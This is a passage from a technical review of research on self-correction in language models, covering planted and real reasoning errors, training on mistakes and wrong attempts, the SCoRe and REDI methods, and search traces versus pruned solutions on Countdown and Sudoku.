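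Unlike the "Wait" experiment, this one leaves the text unchanged, so nothing in it hints at a mistake. The models corrected more errors only because their internal state marked the text as someone else's. Adding "Wait" barely moved the internal state along this direction, so the word must prompt correction in another way, perhaps because it often precedes a second look in pretraining text. The experiment doesn't identify which training data made the models treat their own text differently. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) proposes a rival explanation, based on how errors spread through the model's attention layers.

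In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) varied the apparent source of a false claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96. They planted the claim in a model's own thoughts and asked the model to check its work. They then repeated the claim word for word as a user message, a tool output or an entry in the model's memory. Llama-3.3-70B never explicitly rejected the claim in 30 mathematics problems when it appeared only in the model's own thoughts. The model explicitly rejected it 60% of the time when the user repeated it and 87% of the time when it appeared in memory. Moving the claim to an outside source produced significant gains of 23 to 93 percentage points in 10 of 12 combinations of model and task.

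Repeating a claim also draws attention to it, which explains some of the effect. In a control experiment with Qwen2.5-72B, setting the claim apart with brackets or tags helped even when the author stayed the same, and naming an outside source helped further. Adding the word "Wait" before a user's claim helped little. For GPT-4o, the gain was 20 points with the word and 50 without it. This is consistent with Tsui's result, because Tsui placed "Wait" in the model's own reply, where nothing else signaled an error.

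These findings are in line with the greater confidence that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured when an answer appeared as the model's own.

### Ordinary models sometimes do correct themselves

Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, seem at first to contradict Tsui. They had seven models write the first 100 tokens of a solution, used Llama 3.1 405B to plant one error in that text, and let the original model finish. They concluded that even models without special training in reasoning can correct themselves. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K:

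| Model | No planted error | Planted error |
|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0% | 10.8% |
| Nemo 12B | 87.7% | 9.3% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8% | 12.1% |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2% | 66.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1% | 41.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4% | 89.3% |

The two studies mostly disagree about how to describe similar numbers. In Tsui's test on the same kind of word problem, Llama 3.3 70B recovered from 27.5% of the errors in its own reply and Qwen 2.5 72B from 58.0%. Silver and colleagues started from the view that models can hardly correct themselves, and a rate of 40% is high by comparison. Tsui also measured recovery from errors in the user's message, and Llama 3.3 70B's 27.5% is far below the roughly 88% it reached there. Silver and colleagues didn't test errors in the user's message, so they couldn't have found a blind spot.

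Their figures also show how often correction fails. For models other than R1, a planted error lowered accuracy by an average of 61.6 points, and the three smallest models rarely recovered. Many of the errors were fairly easy to catch because they contradicted the question. One question describes cartons with 15 servings of ice cream, but the altered solution uses 20. Nemo 12B divided by 15 on the next line without mentioning the change. Llama 3.3 70B corrected a different error openly, pointing out that the problem gave an overtime rate of 1.2 times normal pay, not 1.5.

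Both studies are therefore consistent with an ability that ordinary models have but use unreliably. Style seems to affect whether a model uses it. QwQ, an early reasoning model, reached the right answer 66.4% of the time when continuing its own altered text, but only 24.0% when another model had written the opening. Silver and colleagues noticed that an unfamiliar opening often kept QwQ from starting to check its work as it usually does.

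Silent corrections like Nemo's also affect what researchers measure. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, planted arithmetic errors in the traces of three models distilled from R1. On GSM8K problems, the models openly corrected fewer than 6% of the errors. But in 55 to 78% of cases, the model gave the right final answer even though its reasoning ended in a wrong result. Tsui and Silver and colleagues would count these cases as corrected, because they scored the final answer. Chen, Su and colleagues counted only explicit rejections, and they warn that their method exposes errors without making final answers more accurate.

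### Mistakes the models made themselves

Planted errors are good for finding ability that a model has but does not use, because the model would often have got the step right by itself. For the same reason, they are a poor guide to how often models miss their real mistakes. They may also be poor training material. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) reports that training on them did not teach models to correct themselves.

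Tsui took real mistakes by three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and moved them into the user's message. The models corrected only 4.3 to 10.8% of them, depending on the model and the dataset. Tsui treats these figures as a minimum for the share of mistakes that the models had the knowledge to catch. Since the models usually missed the mistakes no matter who seemed to have made them, most probably went uncorrected for some other reason. Some of the problems were very hard for models of this size, but even without the two most advanced sources of problems in one dataset, the rates were only 10.5 to 12.5%.

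Phan, Nguyen and colleagues found a similar contrast. The smallest of their three R1 distillations reached a wrong result in its unaltered reasoning on 17.5% of GSM8K problems. It gave the right final answer in only about one in nine of those cases. A problem that a model gets wrong without interference is more likely to be one it can't solve.

Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens*, reduced this difficulty by choosing problems that each model solved in some attempts and failed in others. Claude Opus 5.5 found the first wrong step in 2,017 solutions. The models had to state their confidence after every step, and at the first wrong one they still reported 95 to 99.9% on average. Theron then had the models continue from a sample of these wrong steps, either unaided or after a sentence saying that the step seemed to contain an error. The table shows how often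 they reached the right answer:

| Model | Unaided | Confidence changed to 10% | Told that the step is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.4% | 27.5% | 37.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.4% | 20.8% | 35.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 6.6% | 8.4% | 13.3% |
| Phi-4 | 3.0% | 24.5% | 43.0% |

The rise from the first column to the last roughly measures unused ability, since the added sentence doesn't explain the error or how to fix it. For Phi-4, which had only 25 suitable problems, the rise was 40 points. Theron concludes that the bottleneck is noticing errors rather than repairing them. The table only partly supports this, because even when told which step was wrong, the models failed in 57 to 87% of attempts on problems they could sometimes solve from the beginning.

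Theron also measured the cost of false alarms. When the stated confidence after a correct step was 10% instead of 95%, Llama-3.1-8B's success rate fell from 81.8% to 68.8%. The loss grew to 22.8 points when the prompt also told the model to recheck its work whenever confidence was low. If doubt gains $g$ points on wrong steps and loses $l$ points on correct ones, it pays off only when the share of doubts that fall on real errors exceeds

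$$\frac{l}{g + l}$$

For Llama without the extra instruction, $g$ is 10.2 and $l$ is 13.0, so at least 56% of the doubts would have to be justified. For Qwen2.5-7B, the threshold is 36%. Teaching a model to write "wait" more often can therefore lower its accuracy if it writes the word in the wrong places.

Newer models also leave many errors in place when they work as agents, carrying out tasks with software tools. In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) collected 129 errors that agents had made in tasks such as customer service, restored the situation just after each error, and had 12 models, including GPT-6.1-sol, continue from there. The best model fully recovered in 16% of cases unaided and in 27% with guidance on how to repair the error. These rates are low partly because a full recovery required undoing the error, finishing the task and, in tasks with a live user, telling the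 user what had happened. The researchers could demonstrate a fix for only 57 of the errors, and they proved that 15 were impossible to fix.

In one of the three groups of tasks, telling the models that they had made an error, or even which action was wrong, changed almost nothing. Guidance on how to repair the error raised corrections from 10 to 70 in 228 attempts at errors with a known fix. Most of these attempts continued another model's work, so the results don't measure self-correction alone. But if the models had only failed to notice the errors, pointing them out should have helped much more.

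## Does training on mistakes and rejected drafts teach correction?

Distillation produces plenty of mistakes, but developers usually filter them out. They could keep this material and use it in one of three ways:

| Use | Text for 17 × 24 | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake with correction | 17 × 4 is 58. No, it's 68. 340 + 68 = 408. | The correction becomes more probable after the mistake |
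| Wrong attempt as an example | 340 + 58 = 398 | The whole attempt becomes more probable |
| Wrong attempt as a negative | 340 + 58 = 398 | The whole attempt becomes less probable |

Only the text in the first row contains a correction. The other two uses can still make a student more accurate, but that isn't the same as teaching it to repair an error it has already made.

### Mistakes followed by corrections

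Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models from scratch on word problems written by a program. Each problem describes how some quantities depend on others and asks for one of them. The solution computes one quantity per sentence, with arithmetic modulo 23 to keep the sums easy. Models' mistakes on these problems usually come from skipping a step and starting on a quantity they can't compute yet.

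The researchers planted this mistake in the training data. Before each sentence of a solution, the program sometimes named a quantity that couldn't be computed yet, added a marker meaning "go back", and continued. It could do this several times in a row, so a mistake rate of 50% gives an average of one false start per step. Every model trained on the same number of tokens, so those with more mistakes in their data saw fewer problems. The table shows accuracy on the longest test problems, which needed 23 operations for models trained on problems with at most 15, and 32 for models trained on problems with at most 21.

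| Rate of planted mistakes | 23 operations | 32 operations | Average of all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.7% | 84.0% | 91.8% |
| 5% | 83.9% | 86.9% | 93.3% |
| 10% | 90.6% | 87.2% | 94.9% |
| 20% | 91.6% | 91.7% | 96.2% |
| 50% | 93.6% | 93.9% | 97.5% |

The models did not pick up a habit of making mistakes. After training at the 20% rate, they went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average, and their correct solutions contained almost no unnecessary steps. To see why, suppose two quantities are ready at some point and eight are not. At a 20% rate, each of the two right choices has a 40% probability and each of the eight wrong ones has a 2.5% probability, so a model that favors likely tokens will nearly always start correctly. At a 50% rate, the gap is narrower, 25% against 6.25%, and the models went back two to four times per problem.

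The model trained without mistakes failed on 22% of the 23-operation problems, so as few as one useful correction in every seven problems would account for the whole gain at the 20% rate.

A model trained only on correct solutions already has some of the information it needs to correct its mistakes. When such a model made its first mistake, a simple classifier could detect it from the model's internal state about 60% of the time. Ye and colleagues used such a classifier to send the model back to the previous sentence for another try, but accuracy on 23-operation problems rose only from 78% to 80%. A perfect detector would have raised accuracy much more, so missed errors and false alarms partly explain the small gain.

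Adding the skill after pretraining was harder. The researchers took a model pretrained on correct solutions and fine-tuned it on corrections with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original parameters fixed. At the 20% mistake rate, its average accuracy was 91.8% before fine-tuning and between 85.2% and 92.9% after, depending on the settings. Updating all the parameters raised the average to 96.9%, but this took as much text as the original pretraining. Ye and colleagues therefore recommend putting corrections into the pretraining data. *RetrySQL* (2025) reports a similar benefit for writing database queries. A 1.5-billion-parameter code model did better after continued pretraining on solutions with planted mistakes and corrections than on error-free solutions, by 3.97 points in one version.

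Most real text has no labeled mistakes, so Ye and colleagues also tried fake ones. They took the name of a quantity from later in the solution, inserted it too early and then withdrew it. At a 10% rate, this worked as well as real mistakes, with an average accuracy of 95.5%. At 50%, accuracy fell to 74.6%. Some of the withdrawn quantities were ready to be computed, so the model may have learned to abandon valid steps.

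### When the student makes different mistakes

In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues tried a similar method on three existing models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, training them to multiply four-digit numbers and solve 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles. A fifth of the training solutions contained one to four planted mistakes, each followed by "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step. They excluded the mistakes from the loss.

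The models scored less than five points higher on multiplication than copies trained on clean solutions. On Sudoku, two of the models scored about ten points higher than their copies, and the third did no better.

To find out why, the researchers cut solutions off just after an error and let the trained models continue. The researchers had planted some errors, and the copies trained on clean solutions had made the others.

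| Model and task | Response | Planted errors | Real errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | Recognized the error | 100% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | Corrected the error | 99% | 40% |
| Gemma 3, multiplication | Recognized the error | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | Recognized the error | 94% | 8% |

The planted errors were realistic. For each of 100 real multiplication errors per model, the researchers generated 10,000 planted ones at the same step, and over 95% of the real errors appeared among them digit for digit. The difference must lie in when the errors occur. Suppose a solution contains 17 × 4 = 58. If a program planted the 58, the student's own calculation probably gives 68, which conflicts with the text. But if the student wrote 58 because its calculation gives 58, repeating the calculation reveals no conflict. When Qwen2.5 failed to correct a real multiplication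 error, it wrote the same wrong step again a quarter of the time.

Wu and colleagues also considered whether checking a multiplication step is just as hard as doing it. They therefore added Sudoku, where checking a move only means comparing it with the rules, but recognition of real errors was poor there too.

The program also planted the mistakes in the word problems, choosing them at random, so a mismatch with the student's own errors can't fully explain the different outcomes. The amount of training is one likely reason. Ye and colleagues taught correction throughout pretraining, while Wu and colleagues fine-tuned finished models for 10,000 steps of four examples each. The type of mistake may also matter. A false start in the word problems contains no wrong number, and the student can recover by choosing a different quantity. To correct a slip in multiplication, it has to redo a calculation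 it has just got wrong.

### Why repair pairs lead to timid edits

A developer can collect real mistakes from the model instead of planting them. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, did this with Gemini 1.5 Flash on competition mathematics. The model solved a problem, received a message saying there might be an error, and tried again. The message was the same whether or not the first attempt was right.

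*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* describes two kinds of fine-tuning data. One contained revisions in which the model had corrected a wrong answer, selected as in *STaR*. The other contained repair pairs, made by joining a wrong attempt to a separate correct attempt at the same problem. The last row of the table is for SCoRe, the reinforcement learning method the paper then introduces.

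| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Wrong, then right | Right, then wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Own successful revisions | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| Repair pairs | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Repair pairs and pairs of right attempts | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

Before training, revising made the model's answers worse overall. Training on repair pairs fixed that mainly by making the model leave right answers alone, and the share of problems it repaired rose by less than one point. Adding pairs in which both attempts were right, to discourage needless changes, stopped the repairs altogether. The researchers compared the text of the two attempts and found that the fine-tuned models often made no edits.

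One cause is that the training pairs contain mistakes the model made before fine-tuning. As training went on, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of those old attempts and worse at correcting its new ones.

The other cause is that the student can do well in training without learning to revise, by learning to solve the problem directly and ignore the first attempt. When asked for a second attempt, it gives its best solution again, which is usually the one it has just written. Kumar and colleagues make this argument about reinforcement learning. When they rewarded the model for correct second attempts, both attempts improved but the gap between them didn't grow.

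### Rewarding the change between attempts

SCoRe therefore has two stages. In the first, the model earns a reward for a correct second attempt, while a penalty keeps its first attempt close to what the original model would write. It can't score well just by improving the first attempt, so it has to learn to make the second one different. In the second stage, both attempts earn rewards, and the second also gets a bonus of

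$$\alpha\,(r_2 - r_1)$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are 1 for a right attempt and 0 for a wrong one, and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. If $\alpha$ is 2, for example, the second attempt earns 3 points for repairing a wrong answer and 1 for keeping a right one. It earns nothing if both attempts are wrong and loses 2 points for spoiling a right answer.

With SCoRe, the second attempt was 4.4 points more accurate than the first. The gain fell to 2.2 points without the first training stage and to 2.6 without the bonus. A model trained by reinforcement learning on single attempts lost 2.4 points when it revised.

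On mathematics, SCoRe mostly taught the model when not to change its answer. Accuracy on the second attempt was 23 points higher than the original model's. Of these points, 7.4 came from better first attempts, 14.4 from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones, and only 1.2 from correcting more wrong answers. The trained model had fewer wrong answers to correct, but it still corrected only 14.5% of them, compared with 9.5% before training.

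Training on repair pairs helped more with repairs in programming, where the researchers trained Gemini 1.0 Pro. It raised the model's success rate at fixing wrong programs by another model, PaLM 2, from 47.3% to 59.8%, close to the 60.6% with SCoRe. But on a test where the model revised its own programs, the one trained on repair pairs lost 1.8 points between attempts, while the SCoRe model gained 12.2. A model can thus become good at repairing a fixed set of another model's mistakes without getting better at repairing its own.

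### Learning to predict corrections without making them

More recent work suggests that using the model's own errors isn't enough if the training method is still imitation. In *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, Qiu and Agarwal (2026) collected wrong attempts by two Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. GPT-5.6-Sol marked an error in each attempt and wrote an instruction for repairing it. The Qwen3 model was given this instruction and a worked solution and continued from the error. The researchers kept the continuations that were correct and made sense on their own.

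They used these corrections for a quarter, half or all of the updates in a run of on-policy self-distillation. The more corrections a student trained on, the better it predicted new ones. But every student trained on corrections did worse than the one trained on none when continuing from an error on new questions. Using corrections for every update also lowered average accuracy on five sets of competition problems below that of the original models, by 7.25 points for the smaller model and 2.42 for the larger.

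This small pilot had only 25 and 20 test questions for error recovery, and the original models already got 86 to 92% right. The writer of the corrections could also see the solution, which Lee and colleagues found can make reasoning worse training data. The drop in accuracy may therefore come from how the corrections were written rather than from training on corrections.

*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar gap between trying to correct and succeeding. The researchers shifted Llama-3.1-8B's internal state while it was answering, which pushed its text off topic. They then fine-tuned it on examples of noticing this and starting again. With more of these examples, the model restarted more often, but the share of restarts that improved the answer stayed flat. The researchers kept shifting its internal state during the restarts, which may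 have limited their quality.

The 5,306 reasoning traces that Tsui used did lead to more successful corrections, but of planted errors.

### Should the student learn to write the mistakes?

Masking mistakes, which means leaving them out of the loss, made almost no difference in Ye and colleagues' pretraining runs. At the 50% mistake rate, average accuracy was 97.7% with masking and 97.5% without.

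Masking mattered more when they fine-tuned with small LoRA matrices. At the smallest size, accuracy was 85.2% without masking and 90.5% with it, both below the original model's 91.8%. A small update may be enough to teach the false starts but not the recovery from them. Wu and colleagues masked every planted mistake and still got poor results, so masking can keep a student from learning to make errors without teaching it to fix them. *Reflection Pretraining Enables Token-Level Self-Correction in Biological Sequence Models* (2025) also masks the errors it plants in biological sequences during pretraining.

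Reasoning traces pose a related problem, because a student trained on them also learns to write their dead ends. In *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026), students trained on DeepSeek-R1-0528's traces, which often branch into new approaches, did worse than students trained on the more direct traces of gpt-oss-120b. Removing the R1 traces that branched most often improved the students' results by up to 5.1% on AIME25 and by 3.6% on average over five benchmarks. The remaining traces still came from a model that explores a lot, so the result is evidence that frequent branching hurts students, but not that all dead ends do.

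### Wrong attempts as examples

A student model trained to imitate a wrong attempt from start to finish gets no example of a correction. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) found in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* that such attempts can still be useful. They used Qwen3-4B to generate 16 solutions to each of 3,000 mathematics problems, which gave 22,222 correct solutions and 25,778 wrong ones. They then trained separate students on each set. Across several models, students trained only on wrong solutions reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained only on correct ones. On tests of science, general knowledge and programming, the average difference was about one point.

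The students improved even on the problems whose wrong solutions they had studied. One copy of Qwen3-4B-Base, trained on wrong solutions, gained 21.5 points on its training problems. Another copy, trained on correct solutions, gained 23.3 points on its own training problems. If the students had mainly memorized answers, training on wrong solutions should have lowered their accuracy on those same problems.

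Yu and colleagues conclude that students mostly learn how to organize a long solution. A wrong solution can teach this because most of its steps may be sound. For 17 × 24, the attempt that ends at 398 splits 24, multiplies 17 by 20 and adds correctly, and its only error is computing 17 × 4 as 58 instead of 68. To support their conclusion, Yu and colleagues trained two larger models on solutions to a few hundred problems that the models could already solve at least seven times out of eight. These models improved about as much as copies trained on 3,000 randomly chosen problems.

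The researchers also tested whether wrong solutions help when correct ones are scarce. When they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 512 correct solutions, adding five wrong solutions for each correct one raised average accuracy on five mathematics tests from 20.4% to 26.4%. The benefit shrank as they increased the number of correct solutions, up to 5,120.

The mixture with five wrong solutions for each correct one was six times as large as the correct set alone, and the student made 15 passes through each. Some of the six-point gain may therefore come from more training and more varied text. A developer with only 512 correct solutions can still use the method, but the result doesn't show that a wrong solution helps as much as another correct one.

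Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Mistakes*, report that wrong attempts can be better training data than correct ones. They trained some students on correct solutions to mathematics problems and others on the same number of wrong solutions, all written by Qwen3-8B, then tested them on mathematics and on three sets of general reasoning questions.

| Student | Mathematics, correct solutions | Mathematics, wrong solutions | General, correct solutions | General, wrong solutions |
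|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.5% | 53.5% | 51.4% | 66.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 68.2% | 63.8% | 65.9% | 75.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 72.0% | 74.1% | 71.3% | 81.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7% | 20.5% | 36.7% | 51.1% |

Tian and colleagues suggest that wrong solutions are more varied, so the student can't fit them as quickly and is less likely to learn shortcuts. Students trained on wrong solutions were also less certain about each next token and used words such as "maybe" and "wait" more often.

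However, many of the wrong solutions may not have contained wrong reasoning. When the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro sort the errors, it put 2,599 of the 3,660 wrong mathematics solutions in a category called "Evaluation System" and only 27 under "Calculation". If the first category means what its name suggests, the grading was at fault in most cases. The advantage was also less consistent when students trained on general knowledge questions and were tested on mathematics. The 7-billion-parameter student did 3.6 points better if its training solutions were wrong, but the 14- and 32-billion-parameter students did no better.

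In both studies, the wrong solutions probably also came from harder problems on average. Neither study measured whether the students corrected more of their own errors, so the results support keeping wrong attempts as examples of reasoning but don't show that they teach correction.

### Wrong attempts as negatives

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Negative Signals*, used wrong attempts to show a student what not to write. Their method, REDI, starts with ordinary fine-tuning on correct reasoning traces. It then trains on pairs of a correct trace $y^+$ and a wrong trace $y^-$ for the same problem, with the loss

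$$\ell_{\mathrm{REDI}}(\theta) = -\frac{\log p_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{|y^+|} + \alpha\,\frac{\log p_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{|y^-|}$$

The first term is the ordinary fine-tuning loss divided by the length of the trace. The second term, weighted by $\alpha$, gets smaller as the wrong trace becomes less probable. With $\alpha$ at 0, the student learns only from correct traces.

Giving both terms equal weight is risky. The first term can't fall below zero, because a probability can't exceed 1. The second has no lower limit, so training can keep reducing the loss by making the wrong trace less and less probable. This also affects correct traces, because they share much of their text with wrong ones. Suppose the correct text is "340 + 68 = 408", the wrong one is "340 + 58 = 398", and both have the same number of tokens. Both begin with "340 +". If $\alpha$ is 1, the two terms cancel on those tokens, and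 the student learns nothing about them. If $\alpha$ is 0.8, a fifth of the upward push on their probability remains.

Long wrong traces also contain many of the same sound steps as correct ones, in slightly different words, and making those steps less probable can make the correct versions less probable too. With $\alpha$ at 1 and a high learning rate, Xu and colleagues saw accuracy rise quickly and then collapse as both kinds of trace became much less probable. Training stayed stable at the same learning rate when $\alpha$ was 0.8. Values of 0.5 and 0.2 gave lower peak accuracy.

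The student was Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and the data came from a public collection of DeepSeek-R1's traces, with 78,000 correct traces and 53,000 pairs. The table shows average accuracy on five tests, mostly of mathematics:

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correct traces, 3 passes | 41.9% |
| Correct traces, 5 passes | 45.8% |
| 3 passes, then direct preference optimization | 47.2% |
| 3 passes, then REDI with $\alpha$ at 1 | 47.7% |
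| 3 passes, then REDI with $\alpha$ at 0.8 | 48.3% |
| 5 passes, then REDI with $\alpha$ at 0.8 | 49.5% |

The fairest comparison is between 45.8% and 49.5%, because accuracy from training on correct traces alone leveled off after about five passes. The gain was largest on AIME24, from 21.9% to 28.1%. REDI's lead of 1.1 points over direct preference optimization is less certain, because the researchers chose the best checkpoint for each method and used one of the five tests to tune the settings.

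The student already had 78,000 correct traces, so wrong traces can be useful as negatives even when correct data are plentiful. Wrong traces used as examples to imitate helped most when correct solutions were scarce. This makes sense if imitating a wrong solution mainly gives the student more practice in reasoning, which it also gets from correct solutions. Using a wrong trace as a negative adds a comparison between right and wrong reasoning that correct traces alone don't provide.

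Xu and colleagues measured accuracy, not whether the student corrected its own errors. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) describes a loss designed to teach correction directly by applying direct preference optimization just after a wrong step. The preferred text is a step that fixes the error, and the rejected text is the step the model would have written next without correcting it. For 17 × 24, the context would include "17 × 4 is 58", and the student would learn to prefer "No, it's 68" to "340 + 58 = 398".

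## When do records of search or editing beat the finished product?

A solver may have to try dozens of options on a hard puzzle before one works, and a training example can include all of them or only the one that worked. Similarly, a training example for a document or program can include every draft or only the final version. Training on the longer record takes more computation, so it is worthwhile only if the model learns something it wouldn't learn from the finished product.

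### One response to a number puzzle

In the game Countdown, a player combines a few numbers with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to reach a target. If the numbers are 96, 11, 78 and 22 and the target is 16, one solution is 96 − 78 = 18, 22 ÷ 11 = 2 and 18 − 2 = 16.

A computer can find this solution by depth-first search, which follows one line of moves to its end, then returns to the last choice and tries another. After computing 96 − 78 = 18, one search reaches 7, 29, 15 and 29 again before it finds 16. A search trace includes these dead ends, while the pruned solution has only the three steps that worked.

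In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained two 250-million-parameter models on 500,000 Countdown games. One learned from traces of 12 search strategies, which found a solution in only about 57% of the games. The other learned from the best solution to every game. Given one attempt at each new game, the search-trained model solved 51.27% and the solution-trained model 25.73%.

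The search-trained model did better although its training data had fewer solved games. But it also used far more computation per game, because each of its responses can contain many tries at the puzzle, while a response from the solution-trained model contains one.

### Equal computation, opposite results

Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025), in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, gave both kinds of model the same amount of computation at test time. They tested the models on Countdown with four numbers, which has 1,152 possible search paths, and on hard Sudoku puzzles that started with only about 20 of the 81 cells filled.

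The Countdown search traces came from depth-first search. For Sudoku, an algorithm filled in cells using seven human strategies, guessed when it got stuck, and went back when a guess led to a contradiction. The researchers then pruned each successful trace to its solution, keeping the same format. Depth-first search solved 285,000 of 500,000 Countdown games, and the solution-trained model learned only from those, so it saw no more solved games than the search-trained model did. The Sudoku algorithm solved about 98% of its puzzles. All the models were trained from scratch and were very small, with 17 million parameters for Countdown and 38 million for Sudoku in the main comparison.

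At test time, the search-trained model wrote one long search of up to 4,096 tokens. The solution-trained model instead made many separate attempts, and the researchers counted a puzzle as solved if any attempt was right. They estimated the computation for $N$ responses of $T$ tokens each as

$$N L\left(cT + d\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}\right)$$

where $L$ is the number of layers, $c$ is a fixed cost per token in each layer, and $d$ is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token inside the model. The last term grows with the square of $T$ because the model compares each new token with all the earlier ones. By this formula, one search of 4,096 tokens on the Countdown model costs as much as about 11 attempts of 512 tokens, though it is only eight times as long.

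With computation matched this way, the solution-trained model did better on Countdown and the search-trained model did better on Sudoku. Both leads held across the range of computation tested, though the Sudoku lead shrank as the searches got longer.

The solution-trained model's win on Countdown depends on having a checker. In both games, a short program can confirm that a solution is right. When the researchers instead took the model's most common solution, it was about as accurate as a single attempt, partly because a Countdown game can have several right solutions, which split the vote. On a task where attempts are hard to check, one of the model's many attempts may be right without the user knowing which.

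### Why the search traces lost on Countdown

One reason is that the search-trained model copied a poor strategy. On games where the algorithm had visited many dead ends, the model tended to visit many too. The solution-trained model had no search to copy, and it solved most games in fewer than 10 attempts. It also solved a different set of games from the algorithm when both were limited to the same number of mistakes.

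The algorithm's success rate also seems to have limited the model. Depth-first search solved 57% of the games, and the search-trained model solved 51% of 200 test games. Increasing its size from 3 million to 144 million parameters didn't help, while the solution-trained model kept improving with size. On Sudoku, where the algorithm solved nearly every puzzle, both kinds of model improved with size.

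Qin and colleagues trained another model on a mixture of 32 search strategies. It did better than the original search-trained model and nearly matched the accuracy of the searches in its training data, but it still didn't outperform the solution-trained model.

The other reason is that the traces spelled out steps the model could have done internally, as the experiments on implicit reasoning showed small networks can sometimes do. Qin and colleagues therefore removed one intermediate step from each line of the search but kept the dead ends. A model trained on these shorter traces solved 124 of the 200 games, although it missed 19 that the model trained on the full traces had solved. For the same amount of computation, it was about as accurate as the model trained on solutions, so part of the problem was the length of the record, not the failed attempts.

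The number of steps in the puzzle helps explain the opposite result on Sudoku. A four-number Countdown game takes three moves, while these Sudoku puzzles left about 50 to 60 cells to fill. A model that makes the right choice 90% of the time at every step would get three in a row right 73% of the time, but 55 in a row only 0.3% of the time. Starting again after a mistake works well in a short puzzle, but in a long one it throws away too much correct work.

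The researchers tested this explanation by changing the depth of both games. They made Countdown deeper by joining two games, so that a model had to reach an intermediate target and then use it to reach the final one. The solution-trained model's lead shrank, and in some cases the search-trained model did better. They also made Sudoku shallower by filling in 10 more cells. The search-trained model's lead shrank at 38 million parameters, but the result was unclear at 17 million.

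### What reinforcement learning changed

Which Countdown model did better also depended on the training that followed imitation. Qin and colleagues trained both models further with GRPO, using the same games as before and a reward for correct solutions.

The search-trained model improved at every level of computation. With 4,096 tokens, it solved nearly 70% of the test games, while the algorithm had solved 57% of its own games. The model's dead ends also matched the algorithm's less closely than before. The model had learned from imitation how to explore and go back, and the reward then let it change the order in which it explored.

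GRPO made the solution-trained model much better at solving a game in one attempt, raising its success rate to just over 40%. But before GRPO, the model could already solve those games at least once in 64 attempts. GRPO made its successful solutions more likely and its attempts less varied, so extra attempts helped less than before. A developer who wants one short answer may therefore prefer to train on solutions, while one who plans to use reinforcement learning and long responses may prefer search traces.

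After training their model to imitate searches, Gandhi and colleagues also improved it with *STaR* and a form of reinforcement learning. The improved models solved 36% of the games that the original strategies had not solved. *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024) combines search traces with finished solutions by inserting the steps of the best solution into a model's own search as subgoals, then fine-tuning the model on the resulting traces. It reports that reinforcement learning works well after this fine-tuning.

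### Too many new ideas

The kind of exploration in a teacher's traces matters even when the student is a large pretrained model that already knows a lot about many subjects, and the traces contain explanations as well as dead ends. As described earlier, DeepSeek-R1's traces were worse training data than gpt-oss-120b's, and removing the traces that branched most often improved the results. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* used about 500,000 mathematics problems that both teachers had solved, so neither difficulty nor wrong answers can explain the gap between the two teachers.

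To compare the traces, the researchers had another model label each step. R1 proposed a new approach in 33.3% of its steps, compared with 22.5% for gpt-oss. After proposing one approach, R1 went straight to another 53% of the time, and gpt-oss did so 34% of the time. R1 was therefore more likely to abandon an idea before working it out. A student trained on its traces picked up the same habit and sometimes returned to dead ends.

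The researchers then deleted a random tenth of the steps in every trace and trained new students. The deletions hurt students of gpt-oss more than students of R1, some of which improved. R1's traces apparently contained more unproductive steps.

The filter used the share of steps containing words such as "Perhaps", "Another" and "Alternatively". The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics tests after training on different parts of R1's data. The last row is for a student model that could write up to 96,000 tokens per response instead of 32,000.

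| Student | All traces | Half with least branching | Half with most branching | Without the longest 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.4% | 59.6% | 56.2% | 54.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.5% | 50.7% | 48.3% | 44.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, longer responses | 54.9% | 55.8% | 50.5% | 48.4% |

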